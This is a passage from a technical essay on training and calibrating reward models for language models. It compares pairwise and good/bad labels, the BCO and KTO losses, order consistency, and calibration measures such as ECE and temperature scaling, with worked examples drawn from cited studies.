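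Comparisons can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge gave two answers average scores only 0.19 points apart on a 10-point scale. When it had to choose between them, it still picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise found that AI judges were inconsistent mainly about close pairs. This hardly affected the overall ranking, because errors about close pairs mostly swap outputs that are next to each other in the ranking.

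Averaging can't remove disagreement about which qualities matter. In the sentence experiments, people judged only how natural a sentence sounded, but a chatbot answer can be more accurate but harder to read, or more thorough but too long. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined annotators' separate scores in HelpSteer2, the ratings that Wang and colleagues built on, and found clear conflicts between annotators in 24% of the pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that people may prefer different answers to an open-ended question even though the answers' average ratings are similar.

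Ties, close pairs and the small number of judges could therefore account for most of the 59.4%. The rest may be a real effect of format, as in the peeling example, but measuring that effect would require two groups of people to do the same task on those answers.

### From seven points to good and bad

About 80% of the Alpaca answers got a rating above 4. If a developer labels these good and the rest bad, two answers picked at random get the same label about 68% of the time (both good 64% of the time and both bad 4% of the time). The figure is probably higher for two answers to the same prompt, because some prompts are easier than others.

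The new labels also keep some small differences and discard larger ones. A 5 becomes good and a 4 becomes bad, although one person's ratings typically vary by more than a point. A 7 and a 5 both become good.

Suppose people's impressions of two answers center on 6 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1.15, and each answer gets one judgement:

| Judgement | Better answer ahead | Tie | Worse answer ahead |
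|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Good or bad | 30% | 64% | 6% |

Good/bad labels rarely put the worse answer ahead, but the two answers usually get the same label. With many labels, the better answer would be labeled good 90% of the time and the other 67%, a gap of 1.54 in log-odds. The gap would be 1.40 between answers centered on 5 and 4, and 1.95 between answers centered on 7 and 6. A one-point difference therefore produces a fairly similar score gap across this range. The largest gap is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how rarely people label two very good answers bad.

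Using a single cut-off to turn ratings into good/bad labels assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated the appeal of images from 1 to 5, and each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of the images, and another did so for 81%. With the same cut-off for everyone, an image would have to appeal more to some experts than to others to be labelled good.

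A developer could raise the cut-off until only half of the answers count as good. Two random answers would then get different labels 50% of the time instead of 32%, so the labels would contain more information about which answer is better. But "bad" would include many answers that people find acceptable.

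## Training reward models on absolute and pairwise labels

Two outputs often get the same good/bad label, but a reward model learns from thousands of labels. In several experiments, models trained on single labels have matched or beaten models trained on comparisons. Almost all of those experiments tested whether the models ranked outputs correctly, so they provide little evidence about whether the size of the score gaps reflects how strongly people prefer one output to another.

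### An upper bound on the pairwise loss

Suppose an annotator accepts one output, which the model scores a, and rejects another output for the same prompt, which the model scores b. The cross-entropy losses for the two labels add up to −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). If the same annotator had compared the outputs and chosen the accepted one, the pairwise loss would be −log σ(a − b). Because 1/σ(z) = 1 + e^(−z),

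1/( σ(a)·σ(−b) ) = (1 + e^(−a))·(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b

1/σ(a − b) = 1 + e^(b−a)

The top line is larger by e^(−a) + e^b, which is always positive. So σ(a)·σ(−b) is less than σ(a − b), and taking negative logarithms gives

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) > −log σ(a − b)

The total cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the pairwise loss. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves this and uses it to explain why developers can train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels alone. If training makes the cross-entropy small, the pairwise loss is even smaller, so the model scores most accepted outputs above the rejected ones.

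A low cross-entropy total rules out small gaps between the two scores but sets no upper limit on the gap. For example, scores of 1.5 for the good output and −1.5 for the bad one give a total of 0.40 and a gap of 3. Scores of 10 and −0.7 give the same total and a gap of 10.7.

The two losses can also produce different reward gaps from the same data. Many experiments create absolute labels by splitting comparisons, labeling the chosen output good and the rejected one bad. Suppose answer A's true reward is 1 point higher than answer B's, so that 73% of people choose A. With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model learns the gap of 1. But if A and B are compared only with each other, A is labeled good 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. A classifier then scores them 1 and −1, a gap of 2, which would predict that 88% of people choose A.

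The gap can also be too small. If half of the opponents are 3 points better than B and half are 3 points worse, one side is almost certain to win most comparisons. A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 50%, so the classifier's gap is only 0.20. A is ahead in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on the opponents as well as on A and B. Real acceptability labels don't have this problem if judges apply the same standard throughout.

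### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which trains a language model directly. It relies on the implicit reward from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π₀ is the output's probability before training and π is its probability now. If training makes an output ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the output's implicit reward is 0.23. DPO uses this reward in the pairwise loss, and BCO uses it in cross-entropy.

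The bound is loose when the rewards of good and bad outputs are both far from zero in the same direction. If a good output scores 9 and a bad one scores 6, the total cross-entropy is 6.00, although the pairwise loss is only 0.05. BCO therefore subtracts the midpoint between the average reward of thumbs-up outputs and that of thumbs-down outputs. Here the midpoint is 7.5, so the scores become 1.5 and −1.5, and the total falls to 0.40 while the gap between the scores stays at 3. An ordinary classifier can learn such a shift by itself, but a language model can't raise or lower all its implicit rewards together, because its probabilities have to add up to 1.

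BCO also corrects for differences between prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, so a model could learn to tell the prompts apart instead of the answers. BCO trains a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, then weights each thumbs-down example by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down example gets a weight of 4 if the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 80%, and 0.25 if it is 20%.

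Like discarding acceptances to balance the labels, this weighting moves the zero point but doesn't change the gaps between answers to the same prompt. The difference is that this shift varies between prompts. If 80% of people like a piece of writing and 80% like a piece of code, an ordinary classifier with enough data would score the writing 0 and the code 2.77.

In their first experiments, Jung and colleagues split the pairs in two public preference datasets and used GPT-4 to judge the trained models' answers. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Subtracting the midpoint closed most of the difference, and in two of the four combinations of model and dataset the result was better than DPO. They then simulated user feedback, labeling GPT-3.5's answers thumbs-up if they had the top helpfulness score of 5 and thumbs-down otherwise. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on these labels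 won the following share of contests against GPT-3.5's own answers:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| Cross-entropy with the midpoint subtracted | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy with prompt weighting | 14.8% |
| Both (BCO) | 16.2% |

These results are win rates, which record only which answer the judge prefers. A barely better answer and a far better one both count as one win, so the results don't show how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another.

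### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues developed their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from psychology rather than from the pairwise loss. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with gambles for money, the typical person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

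KTO keeps the reference point but replaces the original value curve with the logistic function. By default it also weights gains and losses equally. With r as the logarithm of π/π₀ and z₀ as the reference point, the loss is

desirable output: 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) )

undesirable output: 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) )

In theory, z₀ is the average implicit reward of the language model's own outputs, which also measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Generating new outputs to calculate it would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with an output for a different prompt, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. All examples in the batch share this reference point, even if people are stricter about some prompts than others.

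Unlike cross-entropy, the KTO loss levels off at both ends. The next table shows how strongly one "good" label raises an output's score, depending on where the score is relative to the reference point:

| Score minus reference point | Cross-entropy | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When a model gives a very low score to an output that someone labeled good, cross-entropy makes the largest correction and KTO makes almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's small correction can help because such labels are often wrong, though they warn that KTO may also ignore difficult but important examples.

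The shape of the loss matters even more for preference intensity. If a fraction a of judges accept an output and z is its score relative to a fixed reference point, the average KTO loss is

a − (2a − 1)·σ(z)

When a is above one half, this loss keeps falling as z rises, so no finite score minimizes it. With the earlier acceptance rates of 90% for A and 60% for B, the scores would settle at the log-odds, 2.20 and 0.41, under cross-entropy. KTO would keep raising both scores, and A's would rise four times as fast as B's when the two are equal. In practice, the reference point moves, the probabilities have to add up to 1, and developers stop training after a set number of steps. The final gap between the scores depends on all of this, so we can't convert it into a choice share as we could with a classifier's log-odds.

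Ethayarajh and colleagues count it as a related advantage that KTO keeps moving probability toward the answer most people prefer, while DPO stops at a fixed point. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the original odds between them by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), or about 58 if β is 0.1. If the language model originally favored the minority's answer by more than 58 to 1, it will still favor that answer after training. KTO's behavior is useful if the minority labels are errors, but a choice share measures the size of the majority, which DPO records as a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

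### KTO on pairs split into single labels

KTO's main experiments used split pairs, treating every chosen output as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, an assumption Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive. They trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the models' outputs with the dataset's preferred answers. KTO was better than DPO for the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two were about equal for the Pythia models.

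These experiments gave KTO both outputs from every pair, which might have helped it. To check, the researchers trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the outputs and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the test shows that unpaired labels can be about as useful as pairs, but not that they are better.

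The researchers also trained a model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, and tested it on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Training method | Math problems | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
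| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5% | 43.2% |

The last row replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, which turns KTO into cross-entropy with a reference point. This is the version whose scores would move toward the log-odds of acceptance, and it lost 11 points on the math problems. A loss that suits measuring preference strength may therefore be a worse choice for training a language model.

Jung and colleagues got a different result. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did, while cross-entropy with the midpoint subtracted did considerably better than plain cross-entropy. The ranking of these losses seems to depend on the data, the model and the settings. The KTO results are all win rates, which measure which output is preferred, or benchmark scores, which measure whether the language model answers correctly. Neither tests the size of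 the gap between two outputs.

More recently, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, applied these losses to unlabeled text by treating one person's past writing as good examples and other people's writing as bad ones. They describe KTO and BCO as closely related methods that differ mainly in their reference points. Someone else's film review may still be good, and penalizing it also penalizes the qualities that make a review competent. Their method therefore estimates how much the two kinds of writing have in common and reduces the penalty by that share.

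It beat both KTO and BCO on tasks such as writing headlines and product reviews. But the researchers scored each text by how many words and phrases it shared with what the person had actually written. This measures imitation and provides no direct evidence of which texts people prefer or how strongly they prefer them.

### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to select outputs, as in best-of-N selection, doesn't need correct gaps between scores. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal. A reward model is order-consistent if it always gives the higher score to the truly better of two outputs.

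Developers can't check this directly, because they see only annotators' choices. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often when two outputs differ more in quality, and prove that a model that agrees closely enough with such annotators will also agree with the true order. But the proof requires almost perfect data. To guarantee the right order for 90% of pairs, the model would have to agree with the annotators on more than 99.9% of them. The evidence for the approach is therefore mostly experimental.

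Sun and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry model with a classifier trained on the same comparisons, each split into a good and a bad example. They used the classifier's log-odds as its reward. An existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, stood in for human annotators. The experiments used six language models and two datasets of requests about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 40,000 comparisons in the main test. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the golden model scored the picks.

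The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry model. One used the same kind of neural network as that model, so the architecture doesn't explain the whole difference. Another used decision trees, which are hard to train with the Bradley–Terry method.

The researchers also varied the number of labels and how many were wrong. The classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. To add errors, the researchers made the simulated annotator choose the better answer with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and β is the annotator's precision. This mislabeled 5% to 38% of pairs, mostly those with similar rewards. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it got worse faster as errors increased. Since people often disagree about chatbot answers, the noisier conditions are probably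 more realistic.

This experiment compares two ways of learning from pairwise labels. No annotator, real or simulated, judged whether an answer was acceptable. The outcome also depends only on how each reward model ranked the 500 candidates, so a classifier could win even if the gaps between its scores were twice or a fifth of the right size, as in the example of A and B.

Sun and colleagues have a theoretical result about the size of the gaps that Bradley–Terry models estimate, but no equivalent for classifiers. If people choose as the model assumes and the true rewards vary smoothly with the features of the outputs, the estimated gaps approach the true gaps with more comparisons. The result works best for close pairs. Lowering the estimated choice share from 50% to 49% changes the gap by 0.04, but lowering it from 99% to 98% changes it by 0.70, so a small error in the choice share for a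 one-sided comparison becomes a large error in the estimated strength of preference.

The result for classifiers is only a lower bound. The log-odds that an output beats a random opponent are at least its Bradley–Terry reward minus a constant. This limits how low a score can be, but the difference between two outputs' scores can still be smaller or larger than the difference between their Bradley–Terry rewards.

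### Which outputs to compare

Close pairs help measure gaps, but annotators make the most mistakes on them. In Sun and colleagues' model of annotation, the share of correct labels depends on the annotator's precision multiplied by the spread of rewards among answers to a prompt. Doubling either raises the share from 67% to 78% in their example. A developer who can't find more careful annotators can therefore look for more varied pairs.

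One way is to compare answers to different prompts, because those answers tend to differ more. All three reward models picked better answers when the researchers paired answers at random across the whole dataset than when they paired answers to the same prompt.

To find out why, they had the golden model score ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. Ordinary training often failed to produce a useful reward model from the middle-ranked pairs. Comparing answers across prompts helped a great deal with those pairs but made little difference with the best–worst pairs. Randomly chosen pairs were almost as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so a typical annotation project may have the same lack of variety.

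The golden model could compare answers to different prompts because it had already scored each one. A person might not know whether a good poem is better than a good answer about bleach. The experiment shows how useful such comparisons would be if people could make them reliably. It again measured the quality of the selected answer, so it tested how well the reward model ranked answers.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

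Experiments with split pairs and simulated annotators don't show how human ratings compare with human preferences as training data. Wang and colleagues could test this because their annotators had both rated and compared the same answers. They trained three kinds of model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Regression models were trained to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, by minimizing squared error. Bradley–Terry models were trained on the comparisons. The third kind took both answers as input and generated text naming the better one.

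They also tried two ways of using stated strength, which they coded as m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One requires a larger gap for stronger preferences by subtracting a margin of m inside the loss. The other, scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the loss by m:

L = −m · log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The results are accuracies on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher:

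| Training method | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | not applicable |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry were about equally accurate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. Combining the two formats worked best, which suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. The models that read both answers were less accurate, reaching at most 90.0%.

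Stated strength made less difference when the researchers trained language models on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the versions trained without strength, with a margin and with scaling scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, respectively. These differences are far smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points.

Multiplying the loss by preference strength doesn't make the reward gap a measure of strength. If everyone who compares a certain kind of pair gives the same grade, the multiplier cancels out and the best-fitting gap is still the log-odds of the choice share. If the grades differ, the gap combines the choice share with the grades, which may be a sensible compromise but doesn't measure either one. Suppose 60 people call A slightly better (weight 1) and 40 call B much better (weight 3). Ordinary Bradley–Terry puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Scaled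 Bradley–Terry puts B ahead by ln(120/60), or 0.69.

Wang and colleagues also removed the pairs that would have been most informative about the share of people who choose each output. They dropped 10% of the tasks because the annotators' grades were too far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples where the average preference rounded to zero. This makes the labels more reliable for learning which output people prefer, but leaves the model with few examples where people were evenly divided.

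The regression scores are easier to interpret than the Bradley–Terry scores. They mostly stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every answer below a fixed score. The models' developers call them well calibrated for this reason. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and the developers warn against reading them in isolation. Squared error treats every step on the regression model's rating scale as equal, but the developers didn't test whether a 2-point difference in score represents twice as strong a preference as a 1-point difference. RewardBench can't test this, because it checks only which score is higher.

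### Each format wins its own test

The choice of evaluation can affect which training labels look better. *Peering Through Preferences*, which found that ratings and comparisons often disagreed, trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The labels came from GPT-3.5 because the researchers had too few human judgements for training. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003.

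When people compared the answers directly, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Choosing answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 5.0 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons. GPT-3.5's evaluations also favored the reward model trained on the type of feedback used in the evaluation.

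Training on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, but training on ratings led by only 0.7 points when people rated them. The smaller lead is about four of the 553 instructions and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that training on comparisons had a clear advantage in the first test and none in the second. The pattern also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so it probably comes from the judgements themselves and not from the loss function. All of these figures are win rates, which measure only the order of preference.

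A reward model trained on good/bad labels could look worse at measuring preference intensity when the test uses comparisons, partly because people attend to different things when they see two answers together. A fair test would include judgements of single answers as well as comparisons.

### Subject lines on Nextdoor

A company can also make pairwise labels from the reactions of people who each saw only one output. Zeng, Yang and colleagues did this in *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) to choose subject lines for notification emails at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. They sent one group of users a subject line written by ChatGPT and another group the first few words of the original post, then labeled the line with the higher click rate as preferred.

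A reward model for subject lines can be pointwise or pairwise. The pointwise model takes a post and one subject line and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the line is good. The log-probability of "Yes" is the line's score. The pairwise model takes two lines, in random order, and outputs which is better. Finding the best of m lines with the pairwise model requires a tournament of m − 1 comparisons. The pointwise model scores each line once, and these scores can be compared with those of lines added later.

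A "Yes" from the pointwise model means that a line beat its rival, not that the line was acceptable. Its scores therefore depend on the rivals in the same way as those of any classifier trained on split pairs. Nextdoor's system, which used a reward model to choose between the two lines, increased visits by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. These gains show that choosing the higher-scoring line was useful, but this again tests the order of the scores.

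The click rates contained information about the size of the preference. In one case, ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got only 56% as many clicks as the opening words of the post. Labeling one the winner and the other the loser discarded that figure, and the labels would have been the same if it had been 99%.

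## How closely classifier confidence matches human judgements

Calibration tests check whether a reward model's probabilities are accurate, while most training experiments check only which output it scores higher. If a classifier is 80% confident that each of 100 outputs is acceptable, people should accept about 80 of them. If a score gap predicts that 80% of people prefer A to B, about 80% should. Researchers have run tests like this on several reward models, but they usually compared the predictions with a benchmark's correct answers, which don't show how many people prefer an output or how strongly.

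### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence − observed frequency|

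For example, suppose a classifier scores 1,000 outputs and people then label them:

| Outputs in bin | Average confidence | Labeled acceptable | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.066. It is overconfident, with confidence scores that are too extreme at both the high and low ends.

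A classifier can have a low ECE without being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. People accepted 63.4% of these outputs, so a classifier that gave every output a confidence of 0.634 would have an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness and also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the label. The Brier score is about 0.17 for the classifier in the table and 0.23 for the one with a constant confidence of 0.634, so it correctly rates the first as better. Its drawback is that even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually scores above zero.

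Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts look perfect on average. Similarly, a reward model could look calibrated while predicting a choice share of 80% for two kinds of pair whose true shares are 60% and 100%.

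### A correct answer, a share of people and a stated strength

Researchers can compare a score gap with a benchmark's correct answer, with the share of people who prefer the higher-scoring output, or with how strongly people say they prefer it. A model can pass the first test and fail the other two. Suppose a benchmark counts whichever answer most people prefer as correct, and a reward model has learned to predict the majority's choice very well:

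| Pair | Model's confidence in the benchmark's answer | People who prefer that answer | Typical grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A and a copy that misspells "chlorine" | 99% | 99% | slightly better |
| Answer A and the dangerous answer C | 99% | 99% | much better |
| A plain condolence letter and a religious one | 99% | 55% | much better |

If the model picks the benchmark's answer for 99 of every 100 pairs like these, its ECE is zero. But its confidence about the letters is 44 points higher than the share of people who agree with its choice. Its scores also don't reflect how strongly people say they prefer one output in the first two pairs, because the score gap is 4.60 for both the misspelling and the poisonous gas.

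Using one randomly chosen person's vote as the correct answer would expose the error about the letters, since the plain letter would be correct for only 55% of such pairs. This wouldn't help with the misspelling, because voters nearly all agree on each of the first two pairs.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem, instead of only the finished answer. Developers train these models on step labels from people or automatic checks, and often treat the score as the chance that the solution will end up correct. Park and colleagues tested this interpretation by having six small language models finish each of their own partial solutions many times, then counting how often the final answer was right. The problems came from MATH500, a set similar to the reward model's training data, and from AIME, a much harder mathematics contest.

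| Model writing the solution | MATH500: correct in one attempt | MATH500: ECE | AIME: correct in one attempt | AIME: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 27.9% | 0.4% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 23.7% | 2.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 9.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 35.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 47.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% |

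Nearly all of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues say it gets worse with weaker models and harder problems. Their figures support the claim about harder problems in five of the six cases, but support the claim about weaker models only on MATH500. On AIME, the weakest model has the lowest ECE and the strongest has the highest.

Adding the overestimate to the success rate suggests why. On AIME, the reward model must have given Llama-3.2-1B's partial solutions about a 24% chance of success and R1-Qwen-7B's about 65%. It correctly scored the second model's work higher, but greatly overestimated the difference in their chances of success. Perhaps the stronger models write steps that look right even when the solution will fail.

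One cause of the miscalibration is that the reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution. One model might easily complete a half-finished proof that another can't, so no single score can be right for both. Similarly, an acceptability classifier trained on lenient annotators' labels will be too confident that strict annotators will accept an output, even if it ranks outputs perfectly for both groups.

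These errors matter when a developer uses the estimate itself. If a language model solves a problem with probability p, it needs log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. That is 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. Park and colleagues used this formula to decide how many answers to generate for each problem, up to 64. With the original reward model's estimates, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and got 22.8% right. With recalibrated estimates, it averaged 41 attempts and got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it got with 64 attempts at every problem. Part of this improvement comes from the recalibrated version's deliberately low estimate of p, which the true value should exceed about 90% of the time.

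### Why hard labels lead to extreme confidence

With a hard label of 1 or 0, the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, and a more extreme score in the label's direction always lowers it. If an annotator accepts an output, for example, raising its score from 2 to 4 to 8 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 to 0.0003.

Disagreement in the labels normally limits how high a reward model's confidence rises. If people accept nine of ten similar outputs, the one rejection keeps the model's confidence in acceptance at about 0.9. But a large model may be able to recognize the rejected output by some odd phrase. It can then lower its training loss further by assigning a confidence near 1 to the other nine and near 0 to the tenth. On new outputs of the same kind, its confidence will be close to 1, although people will reject about one in ten.

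Training on comparisons causes the same problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained a reward model on only the 10% of their pairs with the largest score gaps. The training loss quickly approached zero while the loss on new pairs rose, and they concluded that the model was learning superficial patterns. Softening the labels improved the model considerably.

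Label smoothing softens labels by replacing 1 and 0 with 1 − α and α. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 1 − α, so when α is 0.1, the best score gap for a pair is 2.20 instead of infinity. This prevents extreme gaps, but the 2.20 reflects the developer's choice of α, not anyone's preferences. If annotators always choose A over both its misspelled copy and C, smoothing gives both pairs the same gap. Recording the actual vote share, such as 0.55 for the plain letter, would be more informative, but it requires several people to judge each pair.

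*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The model predicts a preference from the chance that one answer's rating is higher than the other's. It also learns from hard pairwise labels, and the paper shows that training keeps pushing the chosen answer toward 9 and the rejected one toward 1. The paper treats this as an advantage because it separates good answers from bad ones, but it is a drawback for measuring preference intensity because the pressure is the same for slight and strong preferences.

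### What temperature scaling can repair

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T. Developers choose T to minimize the loss on labeled examples kept out of training. With T at 2, a score of 4.60 becomes 2.30, and a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

For the bathroom answers, the original score gaps were 1.65 between A and B and 7.54 between B and C. Dividing by T = 2 makes them 0.82 and 3.77. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B falls from 84% to 69%, which could be an improvement. But the second gap is still 4.6 times the first, as it would be for any T. If people would give up 100 times as much to get B instead of C as to get A instead of B, no value of T will make the scores reflect that.

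Temperature scaling also fails if the model is overconfident about some outputs and underconfident about others. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 for medical answers that 70% of people accept, and 0.7 for poems that 90% accept. Matching those acceptance rates would require dividing the medical scores by 2.6 and multiplying the poems' scores by 2.6. Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same T, so any T that improves the match for one group worsens it for the other.

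More flexible methods have similar limits. Platt scaling multiplies every score by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression maps the scores through a curve that never falls, so it can change the ratio between two gaps in score, but it can't reorder outputs or separate two with the same score. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a third method, histogram binning, often helped with weak models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the reward model consistently overestimated. They typically failed on AIME.

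Their own method instead retrains the reward model's last layer on measured success rates, so the correction can depend on the question and the steps taken so far. It reduced ECE on AIME from 24–51% to 0.4–10%. Some of that improvement is less impressive because success on AIME is rare. Always predicting failure would give an ECE of about 0.4% for Llama-3.2-1B and 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, roughly what the new method achieved for those two models. For R1-Qwen-7B, however, the new method's ECE was 7%, about half what always predicting failure would give.

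These corrections only match the scores to the data the developer fits them to. Fitting T to correct answers gives the probability of being correct, and fitting it to people's comparisons gives a choice share. Fitting to comparisons suits acceptability classifiers well. Converting their score gaps into choice shares requires adjusting for how much more precise people are when comparing outputs than when judging one at a time, and a single multiplier can do this. A fairly small set of comparisons might be enough to estimate the multiplier, if the same one works for all kinds of output.

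### Score gaps from single labels

The best result so far for this approach comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on four levels of user feedback, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. A language model inferred these levels from users' next messages. Each training example contained only one answer, not a pair to compare. The reward model estimates the probability that the feedback is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 give a score of 3.05.

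This score is an expected rating and not log-odds, so σ of a score gap need not equal a choice share. Peng and colleagues therefore used Platt scaling, fitting its two parameters to half of a set of pairs from RM-Bench and measuring calibration on the other half. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can pick the correct answer despite differences in style. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Larger gaps were also more reliable. WildReward scored the correct answer higher in 87% of the pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half of the total. Its accuracy on the benchmark's normal difficulty level as a whole was 77% to 78%, depending on model size.

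A model that learned only from single labels can produce score gaps that predict the outcome of comparisons quite accurately, once someone has set the scale. But the benchmark's correct answers determined those outcomes, and no group of people voted on or graded the pairs. The pairs used for fitting and testing also came from the same benchmark. Simple rescaling transferred badly to AIME, so the same two fitted numbers might not work for condolence letters.

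*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested whether absolute labels improve a model that also learns from comparisons. Its developers labeled answers good, normal or bad and trained the model to rate them 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. They then measured how well the model's probabilities for the three levels matched labels that GPT-4o and people had checked:

| Model, 32 billion parameters | Correct level | ECE |
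|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The developers credit the quality labels with preventing overconfidence, but the figures can be explained at least as well by the model becoming more accurate while staying equally confident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the model's average confidence was about 96% both before reward training and at the end. The test also used the same three levels as the extra labels, which favors the model trained on them.

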